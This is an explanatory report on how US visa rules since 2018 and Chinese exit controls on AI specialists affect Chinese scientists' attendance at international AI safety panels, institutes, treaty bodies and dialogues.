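# Travel and visa restrictions on Chinese scientists and international work on AI safety

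## Entry visas, exit approval and the kinds of AI safety body

Chinese scientists who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often need permission from two governments to attend a meeting abroad. They need an entry visa from the destination country, which lets them travel there for a stated purpose. Those in controlled jobs also need exit approval from China, given by their employer or a state office, before they leave. Both have become harder to get. Since 2020 the United States has used Proclamation 10043 to bar certain Chinese graduate students and researchers whose institutions it links to China's military. Since the start of 2026 Chinese authorities have also restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary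 of reporting by Bloomberg.

These rules bear on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, so international groups that assess these risks have good reason to want experts from both countries. It is hard to establish whether travel rules keep those experts apart, because a Chinese scientist can miss a meeting for reasons unrelated to visas.

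### From the invitation to the arrivals hall

Suppose an American university invites a tenured computer scientist in Beijing to a three-day workshop on testing AI models. The scientist's employer must first approve the trip. Staff should apply three months ahead and no later than two, according to Beijing Normal University's guide to official travel, *因公出访常见问题答疑* (2026). Once the invitation letter arrives, the department posts the proposed trip for five working days so colleagues can see it. University offices then take seven to ten working days to approve it, and an official passport takes about seven more. Most visas add two to four weeks, but Beijing Normal advises staff to allow eight weeks for a US visa, which requires an interview, and ten in busy periods. The whole process takes roughly twelve to fourteen weeks from the day the letter arrives, before any extra security screening.

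Beijing Normal University accepts only an official invitation letter from a counterpart organisation, signed by someone of suitable rank and stating the dates, the activities and who will pay. Beihang University's *Guidelines for Application for Official Travel Overseas* (2025), written for staff at an institute in Hangzhou, require the letter to come from the destination country, not from a foreign organisation's office in China. An international body that holds a meeting outside the country where its secretariat is based may therefore need a host in the meeting country to write the letter. If the itinerary changes before departure, Beijing Normal University cancels its approval and the scientist has to apply again, so an organiser who moves a workshop by a week can lose a Chinese participant without knowing why.

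The level of approval a trip needs depends on the employer and the job. The British Council described an earlier easing that let universities set their own plans for academic travel without prior government approval. At the Hangzhou institute, however, applications still go to the city's foreign affairs office, which issues the approval paper. Researchers who also hold administrative posts at Beijing Normal University face limits on official travel that ordinary academics do not, which may affect the senior people whom safety bodies most want. Postdoctoral researchers and students there travel on private passports after an internal review. Applicants at the university can read online why an office returned their application, then correct and resubmit it. Neither university's guide provides for an appeal against a final refusal. Elsewhere in the state sector, the controls extend to personal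 travel. The Deccan Herald reported that authorities had ordered some teachers, doctors and employees of state firms to hand in their passports.

Other state bodies can stop a scientist from leaving China even if the employer has approved the trip. China no longer requires exit visas, but *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) reported that 178 Chinese laws contain provisions on exit restrictions, and courts, police and ministries can all impose a ban. In most of the cases Song described, officials entered a name in the border database and the traveller learned of the ban at the airport. A person can in theory ask for an administrative review or sue, but some never found out which authority had made the decision. Under the exit rules in force since September 2026, the authority must give written reasons and explain how to seek redress, with an exception for national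 security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, Sinocism's unofficial translation, 2026).

The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) distinguish such a ban from the lack of an employer's approval, which is generally an internal disciplinary matter. The distinction is less clear for someone travelling on an official passport. Beijing Normal University warns staff bound for visa-free countries that Chinese border officers will turn them back unless they carry an exit certificate from the education ministry. Moving a meeting to a country that does not require visas for Chinese visitors therefore removes the need for an entry visa but not for exit approval.

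For the American workshop, the scientist next meets a US consular officer, who must issue or refuse the visa. A common ground for refusal is section 214(b) of US immigration law, which officers use when an applicant has not shown, for example, an intention to return home. Applicants cannot appeal such a refusal, according to the US State Department's *Refused or Pending Visas*, a consular page from 2013, but they can pay again and see a different officer.

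US courts generally do not review visa refusals. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules That There Is No Constitutional Right* (2024) traces the narrow exception to a dispute over an academic visit. A group of professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and they argued that the government's refusal to admit him violated their own right to hear him. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1972. It held that the government needed only a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason", and that judges would not investigate that reason further or weigh it against the professors' interests. An American host can still bring this limited claim today, but the scientist abroad has no claim of their own.

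Consular officers temporarily refuse many Chinese scientists a visa under section 221(g) and send their applications for "administrative processing", a security check that can involve several agencies. The State Department sets no time limit for the check and leaves it out of its published waiting times, according to the department's *Administrative Processing Information*. The official goal is 60 days, according to the Harvard International Office's *Administrative Processing FAQ*, but some cases take months, and Harvard has found that Chinese, Russian and Indian citizens in scientific research often wait longer than the goal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives a range of two weeks to six months for people who work on sensitive technology. The government publishes no list of the fields that trigger a check. Harvard cannot speed up a check, but it suggests that applicants attach a plain-language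 research plan. A four-month check can make a scientist miss a workshop even if the visa is eventually granted.

Much of this delay is administrative. In the early 2000s the United States ran these checks under a programme called Visas Mantis, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Chinese applicants made up more than half of the cases. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the average time for a check fell from 67 days in the spring of 2003 to 15 days by November 2004, after officials added staff, tracked files electronically and settled each agency's role.

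A US visa only allows its holder to travel to a port of entry and ask for admission. A Customs and Border Protection officer there decides whether to admit them, usually within minutes, although further questioning or a laptop search can take hours. Visitors who are turned back generally cannot appeal to a judge. Seth (2026), in *'China Initiative 2.0'*, reported claims by immigration lawyers and activists that the Trump administration had stepped up its targeting of Chinese scientists in the United States, but we cannot infer from such claims how many people officers have turned back.

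### US visa types

Four types cover most of the scientific travel at issue.

| Visa | Purpose | Who starts the process | Usual stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-1 | Conferences, consultations and other short business visits | The traveller | Days or weeks, normally six months at most |
| F-1 | Full-time study | A school that admits the student | The length of a degree, often years |
| J-1 | Exchange, including visiting research posts | An approved sponsor, often a university | Weeks to five years for researchers |
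| H-1B | Skilled work | A US employer | Three years, normally renewable to six |

Visa restrictions on students and exchange visitors do not always apply to short visits. Proclamation 10043 applies to F and J visas, so a scientist it bars from spending a year at a Californian laboratory may still apply for a B-1 visa to attend a two-day meeting there. According to the legal site EB-5 Insights, the State Department told consulates in June 2025 to examine the whole online presence of student and exchange applicants. The instruction did not cover B-1 visitors.

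A student rule causes harm slowly. If a laboratory loses a doctoral student, an international panel ten years later may have fewer Chinese candidates who trained abroad and know their foreign colleagues. That loss is plausible but hard to trace to any one meeting. Delays in B-1 visas cause immediate harm, while problems with J-1 or H-1B visas affect long-term posts. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Immigrants Increasingly Sucked Into Bureaucratic ‘Black Hole’* described workers whose H-1B visas ran out while they were still in administrative processing.

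### Four kinds of safety body

A scientific panel is a group of experts appointed to summarise evidence for governments. Most of its work is reading, drafting and answering reviewers, which members can do remotely. Meeting in person helps when members disagree about wording or want to discuss evidence that a company or government will not release, but even then they can often work online. In 2021, governments approved the summary of a major Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report line by line in an online session. A visa refusal should therefore disrupt a panel's work less than that of most other bodies, unless it keeps a co-chair from the sessions that settle the text.

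An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Networks of these institutes do more practical work, comparing methods and running joint tests. If a model is available over the internet, teams in different countries can run the same test and exchange results remotely. They need to work in person when the model or the test questions are too sensitive to send, or when one institute lends staff to another for months. Those secondments depend on both longer visas and a degree of trust between governments.

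A treaty organisation has member states, a budget and usually a permanent secretariat, so it is the kind of body most exposed to its host country, which controls who may enter. Delegates can comment on drafts by email, but the secretariat's staff generally have to live where it is based, often with their families. Hosts usually promise to admit delegates and staff, but these promises only help if the host keeps them. The host could also be China, which proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 with Shanghai as its likely seat. Foreigners would then need China's permission to enter.

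Unofficial dialogues, often called track 2, bring together experts who do not speak for their governments. Participants meet to say things in confidence that they would not put in an email, and they build trust over meals and between sessions. Video calls can handle the agenda and the final statement, but they are a poor substitute for this private contact. With perhaps twenty people in the room, the discussion may change if two cannot travel. However, a dialogue has no fixed location and can move to another country. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series between Chinese and Western scientists, has met in Britain, China and Italy.

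Chinese controls also cover some remote work. Times Higher Education's *Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars* (2020) reported that Peking University had told staff and students in a circular to seek approval at least 15 days before a foreign online conference. Scholars in mainland China told the magazine that this differed little from existing practice, but the advocacy group Human Rights in China argued that broad secrecy rules could inhibit discussion of scientific and technical topics. Universities had not enforced such rules widely before 2022, according to Michigan Public (2022). A short call between co-authors may attract no attention, but organisers cannot assume that participants in China can join a formal meeting by video without permission.

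### Testing a claim of harm

To show that travel restrictions have damaged a safety body, one has to establish three things:

1. A rule stopped or delayed a particular person.
2. The delay or refusal cost that person a meeting or a post.
3. The body's work suffered, for instance through a late report, a cancelled test or the loss of expertise that nobody else could provide.

Mandel's case shows that the answers can differ. A rule plainly stopped him from attending the conference in person, but he gave his New York address by transatlantic telephone, so the damage to the event itself is open to argument. There is often less evidence about AI safety bodies. GAO's public report omits the results of the State Department's screening of students and scholars who might pose a risk, because officials considered those results sensitive. Scientists who expect a refusal may never apply, and employers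 rarely announce that they have refused permission. Where no case is documented, harm is possible, but there is no basis for asserting it.

A government may also keep its own officials away from a meeting in protest. Dang (2026), in *US delegation snubs Apec meeting in Macau due to China visa requirements*, reported that in June 2026 the United States kept senior officials away from a tourism meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Macau because of a dispute over Chinese visa requirements.

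More often, a country is absent because it was not invited. Ten founding members launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not one of them, so a Chinese official with a valid US visa still could not have attended as a member.

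## US visa rules for Chinese researchers since 2018

The United States has tightened its visa rules for Chinese researchers since 2018. It began with extra screening for students in a few technical fields, and in 2020 it barred some graduate students and researchers. In 2025 and 2026 it added measures that apply to every nationality but affect many Chinese scientists. Most of these rules govern long stays for study or work.

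### One-year visas for sensitive subjects

From 11 June 2018, consular officers could limit the visas of Chinese citizens studying certain "sensitive" subjects to one year. Since 2014, Chinese students had been able to get visas valid for up to five years. The State Department kept its instructions secret, and *New US Visa Screening Measures Target Chinese Citizens Studying ‘Sensitive’ Subjects* (Ambrose, 2018) relies on press reports for the likely fields, which included robotics, aeronautics and advanced manufacturing. At a Senate hearing on 6 June, the department's head of visa services, Edward Ramotowski, confirmed the extra screening and said it did not in itself bar anyone from the country, but declined to describe it in public.

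Under duration of status, the rule that lets students and exchange visitors stay as long as their programme lasts, a student with a one-year visa could finish a degree after the visa expired, as long as they did not leave the country. The shorter visas were a problem for students who travelled. A doctoral student who flew to a conference in Europe in the second year needed a new visa to return, and perhaps a new security check. The immigration firm Chodorow Law Offices notes that scientists who go through these checks receive visas of limited validity, so several trips can mean several checks. In 2019 the government also restricted visas for Chinese students who researched any technology with national security uses, according to Fortune (2020).

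### Proclamation 10043

President Trump signed *Proclamation 10043* on 29 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 June. It covers Chinese nationals who apply for an F or J visa to study or do research above undergraduate level and have a link to a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and expertise between civilian and military institutions, but the proclamation defines it more narrowly, as Chinese efforts to "acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use.

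An applicant has a sufficient link if they receive funding from the organisation, or if they work, study or do research there or have done so in the past. The order sets no cut-off date, so a bachelor's degree from fifteen years ago can matter as much as a current job. The applicant need not have done any military work.

The order exempts undergraduates, permanent US residents, the spouses of citizens and permanent residents, and members of the US armed forces and their spouses and children. It also exempts people if officials decide that their field would not contribute to military-civil fusion or that their entry would serve US law enforcement or the national interest. Another exemption covers travel to the United Nations under the agreement on its New York headquarters, and any other entry that the United States has promised by treaty to allow. A treaty organisation for AI safety based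 in the United States could perhaps rely on this exemption, but an informal research partnership would have to ask officials for a national-interest exemption. The order gives applicants no rights they can enforce in court.

It also stays in force until a president terminates it, and the Biden administration kept enforcing it. It told the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of people already in the country who met the same description, and by September 2020 the State Department had revoked about 1,000. According to Chodorow Law Offices, revoking a visa does not immediately end a person's right to stay, but anyone who leaves needs a new visa to return. However, CNN reported that the government had expelled some students after revoking their visas.

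### Screening without a public list

The Secretary of State has "sole discretion" over whom the order covers. The department has never announced which organisations or fields count, though a department fact sheet named AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and big data among the covered technologies. Officials have published nothing that distinguishes AI safety research from research on making AI systems more powerful. A doctoral applicant who wants to study AI safety therefore has no public basis for expecting the exemption for harmless fields.

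The border agency's National Targeting Center and the State Department's consular bureau screen the applications. A consular officer can refuse a visa immediately or send a doubtful application for the security checks known as administrative processing. Chodorow Law Offices reports that these checks have sometimes taken more than a year, and that one client waited eight years. Even a much shorter check can make a student miss the start of the academic year.

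Refused applicants may learn very little about the reason. CNN's *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students* describes a student whose visa officer told him he was rejected and handed him a piece of paper stamped "PP10043". The code identifies the order, but not the university, employer or grant behind the refusal, so an applicant cannot easily correct a mistake.

American universities disagree somewhat about how widely consulates apply the order. The Association of American Universities (AAU), the American Council on Education and 39 other associations asked the State Department for a briefing after "troubling reports" that very broad use was delaying careers and research projects. But the Council told The PIE News, an education news service, that it understood the order to affect only a small number of graduate students.

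Recent Pentagon decisions may mean that more employers count against a visa applicant. On 10 June 2026 the Department of Defense updated its list of "Chinese military companies", which now has 188 entries. It described Alibaba and Baidu, which both build large AI models, as contributors to military-civil fusion because of their affiliation with China's industry ministry. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that a link to a listed company may now lead to a visa refusal, which could affect a doctoral applicant who once worked at Alibaba's AI laboratory. This is a lawyer's prediction, and the State Department has not said that it uses the list to screen visas. The list also rests on a different statute with a broader test. Alibaba has sued to be removed from the list.

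### How many people the order stops

Official figures cover only the first two years. The State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* for fiscal year 2020 records 107 refusals under the order, three of which applicants overcame. That year included only four months of enforcement, and the pandemic had closed most consular services. In fiscal 2021 consular officers refused 1,964 visas under the order, and 47 applicants overcame a refusal.

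The published record is less clear after that, because the State Department table for fiscal 2022 has no separate line for Proclamation 10043. It gives 1,764 temporary-visa refusals under all presidential entry suspensions that lack their own line, and the fiscal 2024 table gives 1,102. If officials now count refusals under the proclamation in that line, these totals are upper limits for the two years. They do not show whether the order has become milder or whether people who expect a refusal have stopped applying. The tables also do not break refusals down by field, so nobody can use them to count the AI researchers affected.

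The best-known estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021), in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, put the number of students blocked each year at 3,000 to 5,000. They had to guess how officials would read the order, and they made two assumptions:

- The order mainly targets graduates of 11 civilian universities. Seven are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which answer to China's industry ministry and have long worked with its arms makers. The other four were, like the seven, on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations.
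- It covers every field of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), because Chinese lists of military-civil fusion technologies are so broad.

They then read the 11 universities' reports on what their graduates do next. Of 86,109 graduates in 2019, 8,779 went to study abroad, an estimated 2,847 of them in the United States. Four universities did not say how many chose the United States, so the researchers applied the average share at the others, 32 percent. They treated the estimate as a minimum because it leaves out people who worked or studied elsewhere before applying, former employees of companies such as Huawei, and some holders of state scholarships. Adding between 150 and 2,150 people for these groups gave the final range, which matched what unnamed officials had told The New York Times and Reuters.

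US officials compared the range with all Chinese students in the country, then about 370,000, which makes the share about 1 percent. Zwetsloot and colleagues compared it with the roughly 18,700 Chinese students who start STEM graduate programmes in the United States each year, and got 16 to 27 percent. Theirs is the better comparison for a rule that blocks new graduate students, though they call the estimate low-confidence. Their minimum may also be too high, because it includes every graduate who went to the United States, and some of them surely studied subjects outside STEM.

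The estimate includes students who never apply because they expect a refusal. Zwetsloot and colleagues think these may be the majority, so the 1,964 refusals in 2021 are compatible with the estimate. About three-quarters of the affected students are probably on master's courses. The researchers estimated that around 820 new doctoral students a year came from the 11 universities, and this smaller group matters more to the future supply of AI safety experts. The 11 do not include Tsinghua and Peking universities. If officials treated those two as supporters of military-civil fusion, as some commentators have urged, many more students would be affected.

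### The 2025 revocation threat and the welcome that followed

On 27 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told embassies and consulates to stop scheduling student visa interviews while the State Department prepared to expand checks of applicants' social media. The next day he announced that the department would "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students", including those with links to the Chinese Communist Party or in "critical fields". Both directives came at the peak of the application season, according to The Conference Board's *US Department of Education Increases Scrutiny of International Student Visas*. Fortune (2025) described them as part of a wider campaign against foreign students that included arrests over campus protests and an accusation that Harvard was coordinating with the party.

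Rubio could act without a new proclamation because Congress has given the State Department the power to issue, refuse and revoke visas, as the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains. His announcement did not define "critical fields". The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, calculated that if the phrase covered all 18 technologies on a US government list of critical technologies, it could include virtually every STEM subject and more than 100,000 students from mainland China and Hong Kong, about 36 percent of the total. That interpretation would include undergraduates, whom Proclamation 10043 does not cover.

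In August 2025 President Trump appeared to reverse course, saying that the United States would let in 600,000 Chinese students. USCET's *US-China Education Trust Responds to U.S. State Department’s Announcment to Revoke Visas* puts 2024 enrollment at 277,000, less than half that number. A White House official said the 600,000 figure covered two years of visas and continued existing policy. The president's remark changed no rule, and Proclamation 10043 stayed in force.

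That summer, the United States issued over a third fewer F-1 visas to Chinese applicants than in the same period of an earlier year, according to Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026). The interview pause probably caused part of the drop, and some students presumably chose to go elsewhere or stay at home. F-1 visas cover every subject and level of study, so the figure is weak evidence about AI research in particular.

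### The $100,000 charge for H-1B workers

Proclamation 10973, which President Trump signed on 19 September 2025, required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a skilled worker who was outside the United States. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars in fees. The order applies to all nationalities and lets the Department of Homeland Security grant exemptions in the national interest. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, which appealed.

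Since September 2025, hiring someone still in China on an H-1B visa has cost an extra $100,000. For a large AI company, this is small compared with a senior researcher's salary, but for a university or a non-profit AI safety group it can exceed a junior researcher's annual pay. The charge also makes it more expensive to work around Proclamation 10043. A university that could not bring in a Beihang graduate as a J-1 postdoctoral researcher could still try to hire the same person on an H-1B visa. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that about 18 percent of foreign scholars at US universities already held that visa.

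The 2025 order was due to expire after twelve months unless the president extended it. On 18 September 2026, days before that deadline, the White House (2026) issued a second proclamation under the same title, "Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers", which opens by citing the first. The timing suggests a renewal, but the fee and exemptions may have changed, so an employer recruiting from China cannot assume that the 2025 terms still apply.

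### The four-year limit and the court order against it

On 16 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a final rule to end duration of status, under which students, exchange visitors and foreign journalists had been admitted with no expiry date on their entry records. The department called this a "loophole" that let people stay indefinitely without routine government oversight (Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). Under the new rule, the government would admit students and exchange visitors for the length of their programme, up to four years, and give them 30 more days to leave, as the lawyers Motta-Wurst and Bloom (2026) explained.

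American doctorates in science commonly take five or six years, so most doctoral students would reach the four-year limit before finishing. A student who arrived in August 2027 with the rule in force could stay until August 2031, then would need an extension to finish. The student would have to apply to US Citizenship and Immigration Services and pay a fee, and if the agency refused, would have to leave with the thesis unfinished. Anyone who overstayed could be banned from re-entry for three or ten years, according to *DHS Issues New Four-Year Limit on International Student Visas* (2026), a notice from AACOM, an association of American medical colleges. The rule also restricts transfers between universities, which could make it harder for a doctoral student to follow a supervisor who moves.

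According to the American Council on Education's *International Students Face New Four-Year Limit on U.S. Visas* (2026), students already in the country could have stayed until the end date on their Form I-20 or for four more years, whichever was shorter. Schools use this form to certify a student's course. A student who began a five-year doctorate in August 2025 would not have needed an extension, but one who began a six-year doctorate in August 2026 would have reached the limit in September 2030, nearly two years before the end of the course.

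Researchers on J-1 exchange visitor visas would also receive a fixed end date and have to file for any extension, according to UC Merced's *Duration of Status Rule*, a notice to the university's foreign staff and students.

The rule was due to start on 15 September 2026, but a federal judge temporarily blocked it. The American Council on Education's *Federal Court Blocks DHS Rule Ending Duration of Status for International Students* (2026) reported the order on 18 September. Duration of status continues while the block lasts. The block does not settle whether the rule is lawful, and a higher court could lift it. A Chinese student applying now for a doctorate starting in 2027 cannot know which system will apply on arrival.

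By July, that uncertainty was already affecting computer science. In *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, Chen (2026) interviewed Stephen, a Chinese student planning a US doctorate in the subject, who said the new rule left him facing a dilemma. No consulate had refused him a visa, and refusal statistics will not count students like him if they choose another country. China's foreign ministry called the rule discriminatory, although its four-year cap applies to students of every nationality, and reserved the right to respond in kind.

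### The security case

The US government argues that China has openly set out to acquire foreign technology and uses people as well as hacking to do it. In February 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told senators that China uses "nontraditional collectors" in universities, including professors, scientists and students. At the June 2018 hearing Joseph Morosco, a US counterintelligence official, said the concern was based on China's stated policy, not on anyone's ethnicity. Bill Priestap, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, said at the same hearing that a disproportionate number of the bureau's economic espionage cases involved Chinese citizens.

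Some court cases support these claims. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Ji Chaoqun, who had come to Chicago to study electrical engineering, of acting as an agent of China's Ministry of State Security. Ji had gathered background reports on engineers and scientists the ministry might recruit. In 2020 prosecutors charged Ye Yanqing, a former exchange visitor at Boston University, with hiding an officer's rank in China's army on a visa application. Chodorow Law Offices, which opposes the proclamation, says it has seen security checks catch scientists who used cover affiliations to hide army ties.

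State funding adds to the concern. The China Scholarship Council supports at least 26,000 Chinese students in the United States each year, mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and some awards are for technologies that national strategies name as priorities. Recipients may have to return to China for at least two years. In 2023, the news organisations Correctiv and Deutsche Welle examined contracts for recipients in Germany and found that they also required regular contact with the Chinese embassy. A duty to report gives the state a way to ask students for information and some power over those who would rather not provide it, though it does not make a student a spy.

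Supporters of the proclamation can also point to a gap in the earlier law. An officer could refuse a visa on technology grounds only with reason to believe that the applicant would break or evade export controls. Much of what a visitor learns in a university laboratory is not subject to those controls, and prosecuting someone who has learned a technique does not undo the learning. Before 2020 the State Department told Congress that it lacked the authority to refuse some applicants it considered risky, and the proclamation gave it that authority. The government also has a reason to keep its list of institutions secret, since Chinese agencies could otherwise send people through universities that were not on it.

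### The replies

Critics object first that Proclamation 10043 is too broad, because it bars applicants based on where they have studied or worked, regardless of what they have done. Many Chinese students choose Beihang University or the Harbin Institute of Technology at eighteen because these are among China's best engineering schools, and Zwetsloot and colleagues note that nobody knows how much students consider military ties when they enrol. Laboratories at universities outside the 11 also do military work, so a test based on a university's name will miss some risky applicants and block many harmless ones. China specialists and university officials generally see experienced researchers as a greater risk than students, yet most of the people the order blocks are probably master's students.

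Keeping the criteria secret may hinder Chinese agencies, but it also prevents applicants from planning or challenging errors, and outsiders from checking whether the policy works. Naming the best-known institutions would probably do little harm to security, since the likely candidates already appear on the public Entity List. The government could still keep its intelligence on particular laboratories and people secret.

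Past mistakes are another reason for caution. Representative Judy Chu reminded the Senate committee in 2018 that the FBI had accused two Chinese-American scientists, Xiaoxing Xi and Sherry Chen, of espionage and later dropped the cases without explanation. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped visa fraud charges against five Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties. Yaqiu Wang, in ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), accepted that the espionage threat was real but argued that it should not lead to the persecution of innocent scientists. Critics also accused the Justice Department's China Initiative (2018–2022) of persecuting innocent scientists.

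Finally, USCET, which promotes educational exchange between the United States and China, argues that the restrictions deprive American employers of skilled people and remove personal ties that make conflict less likely. Caixin (2025) reported that the number of Chinese students in the United States had fallen by nearly 100,000 from its 2020 peak. The pandemic, the cost of American degrees and worsening political relations all contributed to that fall, so it does not show how much effect the visa rules had.

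The evidence supports close screening of people with current military ties or hidden affiliations. The case for barring anyone who once studied at a listed university is much weaker, because the government has published no evidence that such people steal technology more often than other students. Critics have proposed narrower tools, including better visa screening for espionage risk, more money for counterespionage investigations and wider export controls on companies linked to China's army.

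### What reaches a short visit to a safety meeting

The security argument is weaker for a two-day workshop than for a three-year post, because a visitor who hears talks learns much less than someone who works in a laboratory every day. US rules broadly reflect that difference, and most measures since 2018 do not cover B-1 visas.

| Measure | Visas covered | Does it affect a B-1 visit? |
|---|---|---|
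| One-year limit for sensitive subjects, 2018 | Mainly student visas | No |
| Proclamation 10043, 2020 | F and J, above undergraduate level | No |
| Limit for Communist Party members, December 2020 | B-1 and B-2 | Yes |
| Revocation announcement, May 2025 | Student visas | No |
| $100,000 charge, September 2025 | H-1B | No |
| Four-year limit, July 2026 (blocked in September) | F, J and journalists' I visas | No |
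| In-person interviews | Most temporary visas | Yes |
| Refusals and security checks over technology exports | All temporary visas | Yes |

Of these rules, the visa limit for party members matters most for safety meetings. Most Chinese citizens can get a visitor visa that allows repeated trips over ten years. Under State Department rules of 2 December 2020, members of the Chinese Communist Party and their families get a single-entry visa that is valid for one month, according to a catalogue of visa sanctions by Chodorow Law Offices. Many senior academics at Chinese state universities are party members. They must apply for a new visa for every meeting in the United States, and if the organiser postpones a meeting by five weeks, the visa may expire before it starts.

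Caixin reported in 2025 that the State Department had ended pandemic-era waivers and again required most temporary visitors to attend an in-person visa interview. A scientist who lives far from a US consulate may have to travel within China for an interview before each US visit.

In about May 2021 the United States told its consulates in China to stop issuing visitor, student and exchange visas to staff of the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Supervisory Commission, and to senior immigration officials. The US government said it imposed the ban because China was refusing to take back citizens whom the United States wanted to deport, a dispute unrelated to AI. The ban could still keep a police expert on AI-enabled crime from attending an unofficial dialogue in the United States. It does not cover the separate visas for official government delegations.

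Whether Proclamation 10043 applies can also depend on the visa an organiser chooses. Some universities use J-1 visas for visiting speakers and short collaborations. If a host arranges a J-1 for a month of joint model testing, the proclamation applies in full, and a graduate of one of the 11 universities may be refused.

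## China's controls on AI experts leaving the country

China's exit controls can stop scientists from travelling abroad even if they have an entry visa. The Chinese government has long controlled foreign travel by people in sensitive state jobs, and since 2025 it has applied similar controls to people at private AI companies. Some of these controls appear in published law, but others became public only because anonymous sources described them to reporters.

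### From state laboratories to private companies

For years China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned firms, according to *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by ThePrint. State firms also hold their senior executives' passports.

The older controls mostly applied to state employees. That left a gap in AI, because most of China's leading AI engineers work at large private companies or start-ups. Some of these engineers had to tell the authorities about trips abroad but did not necessarily need permission.

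Meanwhile, officials had tried tighter controls in the rare-earths industry, which produces metals used in magnets and electronics. In June 2025, Chinese state media reported that many executives at state-owned producers had resigned and that foreign companies were recruiting them. Authorities in parts of the country then began requiring relatives of core staff to apply well in advance for trips abroad, according to Asia Times (2026). They also barred core staff from working for similar foreign companies for three years after leaving their jobs.

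In AI, the first reported step was informal advice, without a formal ban. In early 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned leading AI executives and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. A few weeks earlier President Xi Jinping had met AI leaders and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty".

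At about the same time, staff at DeepSeek began handing in their passports. The company had just released R1, a model that came close to American rivals. The stated reason, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, was that their work could expose them to state or commercial secrets. The article dates this to March 2026, but also places it close to the Wall Street Journal's report, which ThePrint dates to 2025, so the correct date is almost certainly March 2025.

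The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that private AI companies other than DeepSeek were also collecting passports by May 2026. But the version of Bloomberg's report that ThePrint carried mentions passport collection only at state firms, so the evidence that the practice spread to other private companies is weak.

### The Manus case

In March 2026, Chinese authorities barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China, as the Financial Times first reported. Manus started in China and moved to Singapore, and the authorities were investigating Meta's purchase of it for about $2 billion. In April they ordered the companies to undo the deal. Meta has since begun separating the two businesses' operations and data, according to Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site.

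Moving Manus to Singapore did not protect its founders once they were in China. Chinese AI experts who have moved abroad may conclude that visiting home carries some risk, even for a conference. But the Manus ban was part of an investigation into a sale, so it is little evidence of how officials treat ordinary scientific trips. Bloomberg's sources said the wider controls on AI staff were not necessarily linked to the case.

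### Approval for staff and their families

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Officials had already told some start-up founders, researchers and executives that the requirement applied to them. They were choosing people by their importance to the country, not only by seniority or employer. Two engineers on the same team may therefore face different rules, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict who needs approval.

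China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). Bloomberg's sources did not say which office decides, how long a decision takes or whether a short academic visit is treated more leniently than a job abroad.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now also need approval to leave the country, even for short trips. According to InternetUA, two sources said agencies had told several specialists about this, and officials planned to add more people to the list over time. The rule is not a complete ban on travel, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list.

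Controls on family members' travel may matter even when an expert is allowed to leave, because someone whose spouse and children are still in China has a strong reason to return. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, reported outside speculation that officials want to stop whole families from fleeing, but noted that the government had not publicly confirmed the details.

### The exit and entry regulation

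In July 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 841, a regulation on leaving and entering China. It took effect on 15 September. Its technology clause (Article 4, paragraph 3) lets the commerce ministry and other central government departments bar certain Chinese citizens from leaving.

Accounts differ on which citizens the clause covers. Asia Times described it as covering people who break export-control or technology-trade rules "or those who may endanger" industrial or technological security. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises on export controls, also read it as covering more than people who had broken such rules. But MLex's *China links export-control violations to exit-ban risk* (2026) and Song and Guan's *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) tied the power to bar people from leaving to violations.

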